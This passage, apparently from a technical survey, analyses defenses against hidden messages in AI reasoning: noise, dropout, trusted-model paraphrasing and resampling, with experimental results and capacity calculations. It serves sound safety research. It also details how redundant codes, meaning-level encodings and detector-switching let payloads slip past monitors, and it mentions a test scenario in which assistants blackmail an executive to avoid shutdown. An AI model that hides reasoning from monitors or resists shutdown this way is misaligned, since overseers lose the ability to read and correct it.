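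The error-correcting codes in Shannon's theorem need less text than repetition because they spread each payload bit across many symbols. Noise makes a payload take up more text but doesn't stop it. If noise flips 10 percent of the choices, a 20-bit payload needs roughly 38 two-way choices, and somewhat more in practice because the message is so short. That may be a serious obstacle in a one-line note, but it hardly matters in a reasoning trace of several thousand words.

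Flipping half of the choices would bring the capacity to zero. That much noise is acceptable if the choices are between synonyms and the defender can identify them, but not if it also changes numbers, names and negations, as random noise does.

These calculations assume a well-designed code. A code that emerged by accident in training, as Ray described, may have no error correction. If a model puts 20 bits into 20 separate choices, and each choice has a 10 percent chance of being flipped, all 20 bits survive only about 12 percent of the time. If each choice instead has a 20 percent chance of being erased, they all survive only about 1 percent of the time. A code is even more fragile if each bit depends on a combination of choices. For example, if one hidden bit depends on whether an even or odd number of ten choices went a certain way, 10 percent flips make the reader get that bit wrong about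 45 percent of the time, which is little better than guessing.

Codes that nobody designed can also withstand noise. A reader could probably still recognize most of the stock opening sentences in Roger and Greenblatt's election example with a fifth of their words missing. If developers apply the noise during training, chains whose hidden patterns survive it will succeed more often, so training will favor redundant codes. Noise added only after training should damage a code more, but it also damages the model's ordinary reasoning more, because neither has adapted to it.

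### Noise in images and other continuous intermediates

An image or an internal vector consists of numbers that can vary by tiny amounts. Suppose a writer adds a hidden signal with average power $P$ (its mean squared size) to each number, and a defender adds independent bell-curve noise with power $N$. The capacity per number is

$$C = \tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{P}{N}\right).$$

If signal and noise have equal power, each number carries half a bit. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01, where the noise is typically ten times the size of the signal, each number carries only 0.0072 bits. But a 256 by 256 grayscale image has 65,536 pixels, so it still carries about 470 bits, enough for 58 characters at 8 bits each.

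When the signal is weak, the capacity is close to $0.72\,P/N$ bits per number, so doubling the size of the noise cuts the capacity to a quarter. Reducing the whole image's capacity to a single bit would take noise more than 200 times the size of the hidden signal. If that signal is one brightness level out of 256, that much noise would leave hardly anything of the picture. The calculation favors the writer by assuming that the reader can separate the signal from the visible picture and that writer and reader share an ideal code.

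CycleGAN, a system for translating between two kinds of image that is trained without matched examples, shows how far a learned code can fall short of this ideal. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One network turned photographs into maps, another turned maps into photographs, and others scored how real the results looked. Training also penalized any difference between an original photograph and its reconstruction from the generated map.

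A map doesn't show the color of a roof or the position of every tree, so many photographs correspond to the same map, and a perfect round trip shouldn't be possible. Yet the reconstructions were nearly perfect. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The map showed plain gray there, but the dots reappeared in the reconstruction. When Chu and colleagues amplified the map's contrast, they found a fine texture in areas that had looked empty. The first network had learned to store details of the photograph in that texture, and the second had learned to read them. Nobody had instructed the networks to do this. The only pressure came from the round-trip penalty, much as Ray later imagined for text.

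Chu and colleagues then added random noise to the maps and measured the average change in 50 reconstructed photographs. Noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, did almost as much damage as stronger noise. Ordinary JPEG compression also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across neighboring pixels had little effect, so most of the payload was in the finest detail of the image. The code was fragile, but it had not been trained to withstand noise.

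They suggested giving the map an additional channel where the network could store the missing details openly, so that it would not need to hide them. Hoagy's proposal to let a reasoning model write a few non-linguistic bits follows the same logic. Hoagy thought dropout was particularly necessary for those bits.

In *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) trained the networks with faint random noise added to the first network's map before the second network processed it. The noise made a payload of similar strength unreliable, so depending on it led to poor reconstructions. The paper also tests a different defense, an extra network that received the original and the reconstruction in random order and predicted which was fake.

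To estimate how much information the system still hid, the researchers replaced each pixel of the map with the nearest color in the map's official palette, which removes faint textures but keeps the visible map. They then compared the reconstruction error with and without this rounding. The two errors would be equal if the system relied only on the visible map.

On frames from a video game, which the system translated into color-coded maps of objects, adding noise in training reduced the gap from 27.4 to 9.2. On aerial photographs and street maps, noise reduced the gap from 21.8 to 12.3, and the guessing network reduced it further, to 7.5. Noise did not lower translation quality. The share of pixels in the right class, averaged over classes, rose slightly, from 22.6 to 24.0 percent on the game frames and from 23.3 to 24.2 percent on the street maps. A plausible reason is that a network that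 can't hide details in the map benefits more from drawing the map correctly.

The street-map result is the cleaner of the two because Bashkirova and colleagues left the penalty weights unchanged when they added noise. More than half the gap remained. On the game frames, they also reduced the weight of the round-trip penalty, which weakens the pressure to hide anything. The gap is a difference in image error, so it doesn't measure how many bits survived, and it would miss a payload in the outlines of the map's regions, which rounding preserves. The experiment therefore shows that noise in training can make a system rely much less on hidden content without visibly harming the results, in a setting where the useful content was coarse and the payload was faint. Written reasoning has no such clean separation between useful content and payload, because a one-word change can be trivial or can reverse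 the conclusion.

### Noise in latent reasoning

Most recent work on adding noise to intermediate steps concerns *latent reasoning*, in which a model feeds an internal vector back into itself instead of a written word. These vectors are continuous, and a human monitor can't read them. Researchers have added noise to them to learn how the models work, and none of the experiments below inserted hidden content and measured how much of it survived.

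Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, compared latent and written reasoning in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They added random noise to the latent reasoner's internal vectors and to the internal state from which the written reasoner picks its next token. The written reasoner kept its accuracy on grade-school math problems until the noise reached a threshold, then declined sharply, while the latent reasoner got worse from the smallest amounts of noise. Picking a token removes any noise too small to change the pick, whereas a latent vector carries its errors into the next step. In an earlier experiment in *Latent Reasoning via Sentence Embedding Prediction* (2025), a model that turned its vectors into language and back between steps also withstood noise better than one that stayed in vectors.

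Noise below the threshold doesn't harm a written reasoner's work, but it leaves the text unchanged, including any payload. Zou and colleagues prove that the threshold depends on the model's confidence. A token with a probability of 0.99 leads its nearest rival by at least 4.6 on the model's internal scale, and one with a probability of 0.6 by at least 0.4. Moderate noise should therefore disturb evenly balanced choices first, and Ray expected hidden information to collect in choices between equally good phrasings. This selectivity would help a defender, but it may not last. A model that has learned to encode a fact in its phrasing will be confident about which phrasing to use in any given context, which makes the encoded information harder to disrupt with noise.

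Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, tested whether models needed their latent steps by adding noise about a hundred times the size of the latent vectors. They trained a small Llama model with several methods and tested it on the same kind of math problems. The noise lowered accuracy from 37.0 to 20.6 percent with Coconut, an early latent reasoning method, and from 56.0 to 10.1 percent with SIM-CoT, which trains each latent step to match a written one. On a set of logic puzzles, Coconut scored 99.4 percent with and without the noise, so its answers there didn't depend on the damaged steps. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), which studied deliberately misleading changes to the input, also found latent states that the models didn't use.

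For comparison, Cui and colleagues applied the noise to a single token of written reasoning, the last one before the answer. Accuracy on the math problems fell from 61.7 to 0.03 percent. The rest of the reasoning was still available to the model, so the drop more likely came from such an enormous input disrupting the model's processing generally than from the loss of information in that token. Noise can lower performance either by removing information or by disrupting the model with unfamiliar input, and a test for hidden content has to distinguish the two.

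Noise can also greatly change a model's intermediate steps and output while barely affecting its performance. In *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (2026), a model reasoned in latent vectors before writing computer programs. The strongest noise left those vectors almost unrelated to the originals, with a similarity of 0.116 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The share of problems solved on the first attempt fell only from 86.0 to 83.6 percent, which is within the margin of error. The programs themselves changed a great deal, so the vectors influenced which solution the model wrote but had little effect on whether it worked. This is close to the best case for a defender, but heavy noise does little harm here because the vectors contribute little that the task needs.

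### Word dropout

The most direct evidence on word dropout in written reasoning comes from a 2025 experiment by Roger, part of a larger study of paraphrased reasoning. Roger collected about 10,000 pieces of reasoning in which an early version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached correct answers to math problems. He randomly deleted words from them, trained a weaker model on the resulting text, and tested that model on math problems. He did the same with paraphrased copies of the reasoning.

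Deleting 5 percent of the words slightly reduced performance, and deleting 20 percent reduced it much more. Paraphrasing the reasoning did not significantly change performance. Models that Roger trained to write no reasoning, or to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, did poorly, so the benefit came from the content of the reasoning, not just from having more tokens to compute over.

Roger calls the fall in performance at 20 percent word dropout ambiguous evidence. Dropout should have broken any brittle code in the reasoning, which could explain the fall. But the trained model also had to learn to write in the same damaged style, and models have trouble imitating badly degraded text well enough to reason with it. That difficulty would lower performance even if nothing was hidden.

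Dropout didn't hurt the originals more than the paraphrased copies, which is evidence against a brittle code that paraphrasing removed. If the originals had contained such a code, dropout should have damaged it and hurt them more. The result doesn't rule out a code that paraphrasing preserved, or one too weak to show up, and Roger ran the dropout test on only one model, for math.

The size of the performance loss is easier to interpret than its cause. In this setting, dropping 5 percent of words reduced performance only a little, while dropping 20 percent reduced it a lot. But even for two-way choices, 5 percent deletions leave about 0.73 bits of capacity per bit sent, according to Papailiopoulos, and the proportion is higher for choices with more options. Word dropout at a rate the model can tolerate therefore leaves most of the capacity. It may still break a code that has no redundancy,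 so it is more useful for disrupting fragile codes than for limiting what a capable writer could send.

### Rationale dropout

In *rationale dropout*, the defender randomly removes sentences, whole steps or sometimes all of the model's written reasoning before the model uses it.

Hoagy's argument that dropout stops payloads spread over several sentences holds when the payload needs every sentence. If each sentence has a 10 percent chance of removal, such a payload arrives complete 43 percent of the time when spread over 8 sentences and 12 percent of the time when spread over 20. But a redundant payload spread over 12 sentences, any 8 of which are enough to recover it, gets through more than 99 percent of the time. Rationale dropout also does little against a payload that fits into one sentence, which survives whenever that sentence is kept. Removing the entire reasoning blocks every payload,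 but it also removes the useful content.

Dropping steps does less harm when the reasoning repeats itself. If each step has a 10 percent chance of being removed, a solution with ten necessary steps loses at least one of them 65 percent of the time. The model then has to work out the missing step again, guess it, or fail. If developers train the model with steps removed, it can learn to restate important results. This makes the reasoning longer and protects it from removal in the same way that a redundant code protects a payload.

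Training with rationale dropout could also teach the model to do without the written steps. Coconut removes written steps in stages during training and replaces them with latent vectors. In results that Zou and colleagues cite, GPT-2 solved 42.9 percent of the math problems with written reasoning, 34.1 percent with Coconut and 16.5 percent with neither. Coconut therefore kept much of the benefit of written steps while using latent vectors that a monitor can't read. Rationale dropout doesn't supply latent vectors, so the shift would probably be smaller, but it also rewards the model for doing more of the work in its layers, which could leave less reasoning for a monitor to read.

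No published experiment appears to test rationale dropout directly against hidden content. Such an experiment would give a model a known payload, remove sentences or steps at several rates, and measure how much of the payload survives and how many correct answers are lost. For now, the case for dropout rests on Hoagy's argument and on the arithmetic of erasures, by which dropout helps the defender only if the code has little redundancy.

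## Paraphrasing the reasoning with another model

Random noise damages numbers, names and negations as readily as it swaps one synonym for another. A language model can often tell which wording affects the meaning, so it can change most of the rest and still keep the content. A *paraphraser* is a model that restates an intermediate step in this way, and only the restatement goes to the model that needs it.

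### How rewriting breaks a code

When a writer hides a bit in the choice between "job" and "employment", the paraphraser erases it by choosing a word independently of the original, either at random or by writing "position" every time. A reader of the paraphrase then can't tell which word the writer used.

Real paraphrasers copy some of the original wording. Suppose each choice is between two words, and a paraphraser keeps the original word with probability $k$ and otherwise picks one of the two by a coin flip. It then swaps the word with probability $p = (1-k)/2$, and $1-h(p)$ bits get through per choice, as in the binary symmetric channel. This is 0.39 bits at 70 percent copying, 0.19 at 50 percent and 0.03 at 20 percent. Even 0.03 bits per choice adds up to about 15 bits over 500 choices.

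A paraphraser can scramble hidden information without knowing how it is encoded. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), which sets out how a developer might argue that a monitored system is safe, points out that a paraphraser may misjudge which parts of the text carry the encoded meaning and so preserve only the apparent meaning.

### Why the paraphraser should be a trusted model

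If the paraphraser is a copy of the model that wrote the text, it can decode the payload too, and may treat it as part of the text's meaning and carry it over into the new wording. Roger and Greenblatt therefore call for a trusted model that is too weak to read the hidden information and preserve it. They expect such a model to keep the quality of the text high in many cases, because rewriting an answer is often easier than producing one. But most of the problems with paraphrasing arise because a weaker model also understands less of what it rewrites.

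A model may not be a safe paraphraser just because it is weak. Anwar and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to reason in a simple cipher, then asked other models to extract a secret from the resulting texts. After 4,000 training examples, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini recovered the secret from 92 percent of the texts, while the newer GPT-5 recovered it from 46 percent. The researchers suggest that models from one family may share tendencies that make each other's codes easier to decode, or that GPT-5's stricter safeguards may have lowered its recovery rate. If shared tendencies are the reason, a small model from the same family as the one that wrote the reasoning could be a worse choice of paraphraser than an unrelated model.

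How much of the payload a paraphraser removes also depends on what it can see. With only the text, it has to keep every statement, including an irrelevant remark that contains the payload, whereas with the question as well, it can keep only the information that helps to answer it. Roger and Greenblatt tried both versions, and the one with the question removed considerably more of the payload, especially when the payload was in irrelevant details. Because the question is public, showing it to the paraphraser doesn't give the payload another channel, and the data processing bound still applies.

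A paraphraser that knows the question may also start answering it. One rewrite in Roger and Greenblatt concerns the probability of drawing a king and then a heart. The original answer multiplied 1/52 by 1/4 and gave 1/20. The paraphraser kept the faulty method but corrected the product to 1/208. The right answer to the question is 1/52. Anyone who saw only the rewrite would miss the model's arithmetic mistake, so a monitor should read the original as well.

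### Measuring what survives a rewrite

The most thorough test of this defense is still Roger and Greenblatt's from 2023. It used the chain described earlier, in which a writer hides a random string of bits in an answer and a reader tries to recover the string from the altered answer. The defender, GPT-3.5-Turbo, rewrote each answer with or without seeing the question. The writer was GPT-4 in most of the tests, so a weaker model rewrote a stronger model's text, as it would in practice.

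GPT-4 also judged the quality of the answers. It compared each answer with a reference answer from an older model, and the quality score was the share of comparisons the answer won.

The researchers took about 250 questions from each of two datasets, AlpacaEval and AQUA-RAT. AlpacaEval contains varied instructions, many of them open-ended, which leave a writer plenty of room to hide information. AQUA-RAT contains math problems, where a good rewrite mainly has to preserve a few key insights.

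Two of the six hiding methods came from watermarking, which marks text as machine-written by slightly shifting word probabilities throughout. These needed direct access to the probabilities, so Llama2-7B-Chat generated the text. Two others hid 4 or 6 bits in one place, either the opening or an irrelevant detail. In the last two, the model received 30 bits and had to find its own way to hide them.

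Before rewriting, some methods could hide several bits per answer with no noticeable loss of quality. After rewriting, the capacity was almost always below 2 bits per answer, which is the basis of the headline limit of 3 bits per kilobyte. Roger and Greenblatt estimated this capacity from the share of strings that the reader recovered perfectly. Only the methods that had most damaged the writer's own answers got more than 1 bit through.

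The loss of quality depended on the task. On math, the loss was very small compared with the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the question-aware rewrites did better than methods that regenerate the reasoning. On the open-ended instructions, rewriting lowered the quality score by 8 percent even when the answers contained no payload.

The math result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge rated only how good the reasoning appeared. The researchers had it ignore whether the final answer was correct, since a final answer is too easy to copy. A paraphrase that introduced a subtle error into a derivation could therefore have scored well. The researchers also warn that code and scientific papers might be harder to paraphrase than either of their datasets.

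On the other hand, the test favored the writer, which was given the payload and only had to hide it. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) found that models learn to hide a given message more easily than they learn to reason in hidden form. Roger and Greenblatt may therefore have measured more capacity than a model of similar strength could use for reasoning. They acknowledge, however, that the loss of quality from paraphrasing might become unacceptable if the writer is far stronger than the paraphraser.

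At October 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase GPT-4's output raised the cost by about 5 percent. It also made answers take 50 percent longer, because GPT-3.5-Turbo was only twice as fast as GPT-4. Roger and Greenblatt expected paraphrasing to cause little loss of quality in programming, planning, medicine or law, where a large model's main advantage is insight that can be put in other words. They expected a greater loss in poetry or in editing a text for clarity, where quality depends on the exact wording.

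### Rewriting a long trace in pieces

A 20-kilobyte reasoning trace, roughly 3,300 words, has about 12,000 bits of entropy at the rate Roger and Greenblatt estimated for Llama2-7B-Chat. If the paraphraser rewrites each kilobyte before the model continues, about 3 bits of hidden information get through each time. If the model can reread everything so far, up to 60 bits can build up by the end, enough to encode an 18-digit number.

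Paraphrasing limits what hidden content reaches the next piece, but it doesn't prevent hidden reasoning within a piece. While the model writes each one-kilobyte piece, its original words remain in its context, and it can use any code in them. Shorter pieces would leave less room for hidden reasoning, but a paraphraser can do little with a few words at a time.

The system also has to make the model process the rewritten text from scratch. A Transformer normally stores the internal vectors it computed for earlier words and reuses them when processing later words. If the system replaced the visible text but kept those vectors, the model would continue from its original text.

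Smaller pieces also require more computation if the paraphraser needs the earlier text as context for the current piece. If it rereads everything up to that point at each of the 20 handovers, it reads 210 kilobytes in total, compared with 20 kilobytes for a single pass. Storing the paraphraser's intermediate results would avoid most of this rereading.

### Text that is hard to paraphrase

Roger and Greenblatt describe two reasons a paraphraser might leave a payload in place. It may understand the text but be unable to write a good alternative, or it may not understand the text well enough to identify what it can safely change.

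The choice of an example can create the first problem. Suppose a strong model illustrates an abstract idea with one of sixteen equally good examples. The paraphraser may detect that this choice could be hiding 4 bits but be too weak to explain the idea well with a different example.

A large prime number for use in cryptography is a more extreme case. There are about $2^{1013}$ primes with 1,024 binary digits, so the choice of one can carry about 1,013 bits. At 3 bits per kilobyte, the same payload would need nearly 340 kilobytes of paraphrased prose. A weak language model can't write down another prime of that size unaided, but it could run a standard program that generates one. Replacing the original prime this way would work unless something else already depends on it.

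The order of function calls in a program shows the second problem. If ten calls don't depend on one another, they can run in 3,628,800 different orders, so the choice of order can carry almost 22 bits of hidden information. Shuffling the calls would erase that information, but it could also break the program if one call depends on another in a way that isn't obvious, and finding that out may take a deep understanding of the whole codebase.

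As a remedy, Roger and Greenblatt propose that an evaluator score the writer's text and mark it down for being hard to paraphrase or understand. The writer would lose points for using an unusual example when a standard one exists, such as the first in the relevant Wikipedia article, or for using a prime that doesn't come from a common cryptographic library. For code, the evaluator could enforce a style standard that leaves few optional choices, for example by fixing the order of independent calls.

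This can work even if the writer doesn't comply every time. If it uses the standard example 99 times in 100 and otherwise picks one of the fifteen others at random, the choice of example has an entropy of about 0.12 bits, down from 4. However, the standard example is sometimes not the best one, and the penalty makes the writer less likely to note this.

Roger and Greenblatt tested a simple version of the penalty, with GPT-3.5-Turbo rating how suspicious each answer looked. They needed it because some payloads were conspicuous and still got past the paraphraser. Suppose a payload of $n$ bits is hidden so that the reader and the paraphraser each notice it with probability $q$, independently of each other. It gets through when the reader notices it and the paraphraser doesn't, so the capacity is roughly

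$$C \approx n\,q\,(1-q).$$

For a 30-bit payload, this is 7.5 bits at $q = 0.5$ and 2.7 bits at $q = 0.1$ or $q = 0.9$. Improving the paraphraser's detection helps little if the reader's detection improves equally, until both detect nearly everything.

The suspicion judge ruled out the most blatant high-capacity methods. A writer that checked its answers with the same kind of judge, and hid nothing whenever the judge flagged them, still got an average of 2 bits through. It incurred no suspicion penalty and lost only a little quality. The paper's headline limit therefore depends on both a question-aware paraphraser and a penalty for abnormal text. Roger and Greenblatt didn't train a paraphraser for the task, and they left out attacks that depend on the quirks of one paraphraser.

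### What a faithful rewrite has to keep

The main limit of paraphrasing is that it is meant to preserve what a text says, so it also preserves any hidden content encoded in the choice of what to say. A more accurate paraphraser preserves that content more reliably.

Anwar and colleagues demonstrated this with their loan applications. They trained a model to hide one yes-or-no fact about each applicant in a summary, using two codes based on format, two on wording and two on meaning. A copy of the base model without this training then rewrote the summary, and the trained model read the result and made a decision that depended on the hidden fact. The rewrite was either light or heavy. The light rewrite kept the structure and all the details. For the heavy rewrite, the paraphraser was told to disrupt every surface feature that might hold a code.

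| Where the fact was hidden | Correct decisions, original text | After the light rewrite | After the heavy rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 100% | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Wording | 100% | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |

The light rewrite fully removed only one of the six codes. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. If errors are equally common for both values of the hidden fact, 84 percent accuracy corresponds to 0.37 bits of information out of a possible 1, and 74 percent to 0.17. Even 38 percent accuracy leaves a little information, because a reader who knew the guesses were usually wrong could reverse them and be right 62 percent of the time.

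Neither rewrite did much to disrupt the codes based on meaning. In the heavy rewrites for one of them, 83 percent of the adjacent word pairs were new, but the reader made every decision correctly because the summary still presented the applicant's education as a strength or as a weakness.

The heavy rewrite also damaged legitimate content. A language model compared the originals with the rewrites and judged the content intact in 97 percent of the light rewrites but only 84 percent of the heavy ones. In one case, the paraphraser turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenses of the same amount. In others, it replaced exact figures with vague phrases or left them out.

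These errors tended to favor approval. Anwar and colleagues gave a reader 2,000 summaries that contained no code and compared its decisions before and after the heavy rewrite. The small drop in overall accuracy, from 69 to 66 percent, hid this bias. Accuracy fell from 67 to 59 percent on applications that deserved rejection and rose from 71 to 74 percent on those that deserved acceptance. The grounds for rejecting a loan were often specific numbers, such as expenses larger than income, and the vaguer text made them easier to miss.

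The researchers planted these codes by training on explicit examples. Codes that arise on their own may be less distinct and easier to disrupt. Loan summaries also leave more room for judgment than math solutions do, though the choice of which method to try first on a math problem could still carry a payload. *Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026) found that information in a model's style of reasoning survived ordinary paraphrasing better than information in its wording, and that a paraphraser told which features to even out removed much of what was left.

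To give such an instruction, the defender has to know or guess which choices carry the payload, and the text must be able to do without them. An instruction to standardize every choice would also remove the findings.

The methods that Roger and Greenblatt tested relied mostly on wording, openings and irrelevant or conspicuous details, which a question-aware paraphraser with a suspicion judge can remove. But a kilobyte of text, about 170 words, might also contain three free choices, each between two equally relevant points. Those choices alone could carry 3 bits through a perfect paraphrase, which matches the figure of 3 bits per kilobyte.

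### A paraphraser trained to expose hidden content

A paraphraser can also state a hidden payload in plain words. The model that wrote the text can still use the information, but so can any other reader, which closes the steganographic gap. Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser to do this.

The researchers started with a model that tracks a coin through a series of flips and had been trained to write code words for heads and tails. Its reasoning helped it but was almost useless to a second model trained on the same task without the code. Each model had to answer without any further reasoning. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to rewrite the coded reasoning.

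Let $d$ be 1 if a model answers correctly without the trace and 0 if it doesn't, and let $e$ be the same for its answer with the rewritten trace. The subscript $R$ stands for the model that knows the code and $S$ for the outside reader. Let $b_R$ record whether the model that knows the code was right with the original trace. Apart from a penalty for badly formatted output, the reward was

$$r = -\bigl[(e_R-d_R)-(e_S-d_S)\bigr] - \max(0,\;b_R-e_R).$$

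The first part of the reward is the steganographic gap for that trace with its sign reversed, so a smaller gap gives a higher reward. The second part is there to stop the paraphraser from shrinking the gap by ruining the trace for both readers. If the rewrite makes the model that knows the code go from right to wrong, the first part rises by 1 and the second falls by 1, so the total doesn't change. If the rewrite makes the outside reader go from wrong to right, the total rises by 1, so exposing the content is the better strategy.

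Before training, seeing a trace raised the outside reader's accuracy by only 3.5 percentage points. Seeing the trained paraphraser's rewrites raised it by 48 points, while the gain for the model that knew the code stayed at 51 points. The gap between the two gains, as a share of the second model's gain, fell from 0.93 to 0.06. A paraphraser trained with the same reward without its gap term left the gap at 0.91.

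This result comes from a very simple code, and the paraphraser may not have had to break it. Plain words in the traces still showed whether each flip landed on the same side as the one before or on a different side. A paraphraser could work out every later position from those words and the starting side, and ignore the code words. The method also requires a task with known answers, access to the model that knows the code, and an outside reader of similar ability.

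Exposing the hidden content helps with monitoring, because the model keeps its performance and the monitor can see what the model was relying on. It would not stop two models from coordinating, since the second model still receives the information. To prevent that, the defender would have to read the exposed message and block it.

### Rewriting everything or only what looks suspicious

Because rewriting takes time and somewhat reduces quality, a developer might want to rewrite only the texts that a detector flags. In *StegoGuard-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) measured how much protection is lost by doing this. They generated responses with two small open models and hid payloads in them by steering word choices as the model wrote, swapping synonyms in the finished text, or inserting invisible characters. They compared 104 clean responses with three encoded versions of each. They used Gemma-2-2B,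 a small Google model, for the rewriting.

Rewriting every text left the reader able to recover in full none of the 104 messages hidden in steered word choices and only one of the 104 hidden in synonyms. A simple filter removed all the invisible characters without a paraphraser, but it had no effect on the other two kinds of hidden message.

The results changed when a detector decided which texts to rewrite:

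| | Every text rewritten | Sensitive detector | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages in steered word choices stopped | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 | 51 of 104 |
| Messages in synonyms stopped | 103 of 104 | 72 of 104 | 1 of 104 |
| Clean responses rewritten | 104 of 104 | 35 of 104 | 1 of 104 |

The cautious detector flagged one synonym message in 104 and one clean response in 104, so it detected synonym messages no better than chance. These messages were only 1 to 4 bits long and changed very little of the text, which probably made them hard to detect. The paraphraser worked equally well in every column, but the system used it more often in some than in others.

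Selective rewriting also gives a sender a reason to switch to whatever the detector misses. In a pilot with 48 responses, Dimgba and Williams let a simulated sender change to the other kind of word-based code after each failure. This sender delivered 19 or 20 bits per round, compared with about 10 for one that never changed. The gain came from only six or seven responses and wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

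Adding randomness to the paraphraser didn't help. Messages hidden in the choice of synonyms survived 10 of 312 randomized rewrites (about 3 percent), compared with 1 of 104 (about 1 percent) when the paraphraser always produced its most likely wording. This fits the idea that consistent rewording erases the writer's word choices as well as random rewording does.

A message counted as stopped if the original decoder did not recover the whole message, so part of it may have survived. The result of 103 out of 104 was measured only for these codes and decoders.

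Dimgba and Williams measured the loss of usefulness on the pilot's 48 clean responses, of which the system rewrote 16. On a scale where 1 means identical, the rewritten responses had an average similarity to the originals of 0.960, and the lowest was 0.924. The average over all 48 was higher, at 0.987, because it includes the 32 responses that the system left alone. An automated score for how well a response followed its instructions fell by about 0.01 on average over all 48, or about 0.03 per rewritten response.

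These losses look small, but the same Gemma model did the rewriting and the scoring, and no person checked the results. Dimgba and Williams note that a similarity score can't show whether the rewriting preserved facts, code or a user's constraints. An error like the one in the loan summaries, where annual expenses became monthly, changes a single word and would barely affect such a score.

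## Resampling and regenerating steps

A faithful paraphrase keeps any payload that lies in the choice of what to say. Resampling can remove that kind of payload too, because the defender replaces the step with a newly generated one. Whether it does depends on what is in the context of the model that generates the new step.

Researchers use the word "resampling" for three operations. A developer can redraw a step from the same model in the same context, or have a trusted model that never saw the payload write the step instead. A researcher can also leave a step in place and redraw everything after it many times, which measures how much that step affected the final answer but removes nothing from the text the reader receives.

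### Redrawing a step from the same model

A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so two runs from the same point tend to give different texts. The differences come from random sampling, while anything the texts reliably share, including any hidden code the model learned in training, comes from the context and the weights.

Let $A_1$ be the original step, $A_2$ the redraw and $Q$ the public question. Suppose the payload $M$ is already in the model's context, perhaps as a fact from a private document or a result hidden in an earlier step. The model then writes both texts from the same context with the same probabilities, so

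$$I(M;A_2 \mid Q) = I(M;A_1 \mid Q).$$

On average, the redraw removes none of the payload. The data processing bound gives no protection here, because the payload reaches the new text directly from the context, without having to pass through $A_1$.

For example, a model might write "job" for one value of a yes-or-no fact and "employment" for the other, and follow this rule 90 percent of the time. If the two values are equally likely, one draft reveals 0.53 bits about the fact, and so does a redraft. If the reader can see both drafts, the reader gets 0.74 bits, more than with no defense.

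A redraw erases a payload that exists only in the discarded sample. If a model makes up a random password while writing a step, the redraw will almost certainly contain a different one. Redrawing also works against a code that the model rarely uses. Suppose the model writes a coded step once in 100 draws, a detector catches 90 percent of coded steps, and the system redraws each caught step once. The share of coded steps falls from 1 percent to about 0.11 percent. But if the model puts the code in every step, every redraw contains it too. Redrawing until the detector raises no alarm doesn't help in that case, because the step that passes still contains code that the detector missed.

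Openly stated ideas can also come back after a redraw. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied four reasoning models in a test scenario where an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. The assistant sometimes resorts to blackmail. The researchers redrew individual sentences of the reasoning and counted the redraws needed before a sentence's meaning stopped reappearing later in the text. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after roughly one to four redraws, but important planning statements were harder to remove. A single redraw may therefore only postpone an idea that the context strongly suggests.

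### Having a trusted model write the step

If a trusted model writes a step from the public question alone, the step can't carry a payload, but it loses everything the stronger model contributed. In a long task, the trusted model may need to read the stronger model's earlier steps to know where to continue, and those steps can contain a payload. The guarantee then holds only if the defender has replaced those earlier steps too, which leaves the trusted model doing the whole task.

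Paraphrase and full regeneration differ in how much the new text may depend on the original. Roger and Greenblatt compared several degrees of dependence to find out whether their question-aware paraphraser was restating GPT-4's reasoning or solving the problem again. They used the five-option math questions from their paraphrasing test, with GPT-4 again as the writer and GPT-3.5-Turbo as the trusted model.

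The researchers tried four simpler ways to remove GPT-4's reasoning. The first was to delete it and keep only the final answer. The second was to put the same fixed text before every final answer. In the third, GPT-3.5-Turbo solved the problem itself, and the researchers replaced its final answer with GPT-4's. In the fourth, GPT-3.5-Turbo saw GPT-4's final answer as a hint and wrote completely new reasoning.

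All four versions depend on GPT-4's text only through a choice among five options, which can carry at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits.

| What the reader receives | What it takes from GPT-4's text | Limit on the payload |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo's own reasoning and answer | Nothing | 0 bits |
| GPT-4's final answer with no reasoning, a fixed text or new reasoning | The choice among five options | 2.3 bits |
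| A paraphrase by GPT-3.5-Turbo | The meaning and some of the wording | No fixed limit, but almost always under 2 bits in tests |
| GPT-4's original text | Everything | Probably several hundred bits |

The 2.3-bit limit is close to what Roger and Greenblatt measured after paraphrasing, but the limit holds for every possible code. A writer would also find it hard to use all 2.3 bits, since choosing an option to send a message usually means giving a wrong answer.

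The question-aware paraphrase kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the four simpler methods kept less. The judge scored only the reasoning, so the two methods that left no reasoning or only a fixed text were bound to do badly.

The comparison with the hinted version is more informative, because GPT-3.5-Turbo was given GPT-4's answer in both cases but produced better reasoning when it was also given GPT-4's steps. Those steps therefore contained something that the weaker model could restate but not produce on its own, and regeneration loses it. Roger and Greenblatt ran this comparison only on math, because the two models scored too similarly on the open-ended instructions.

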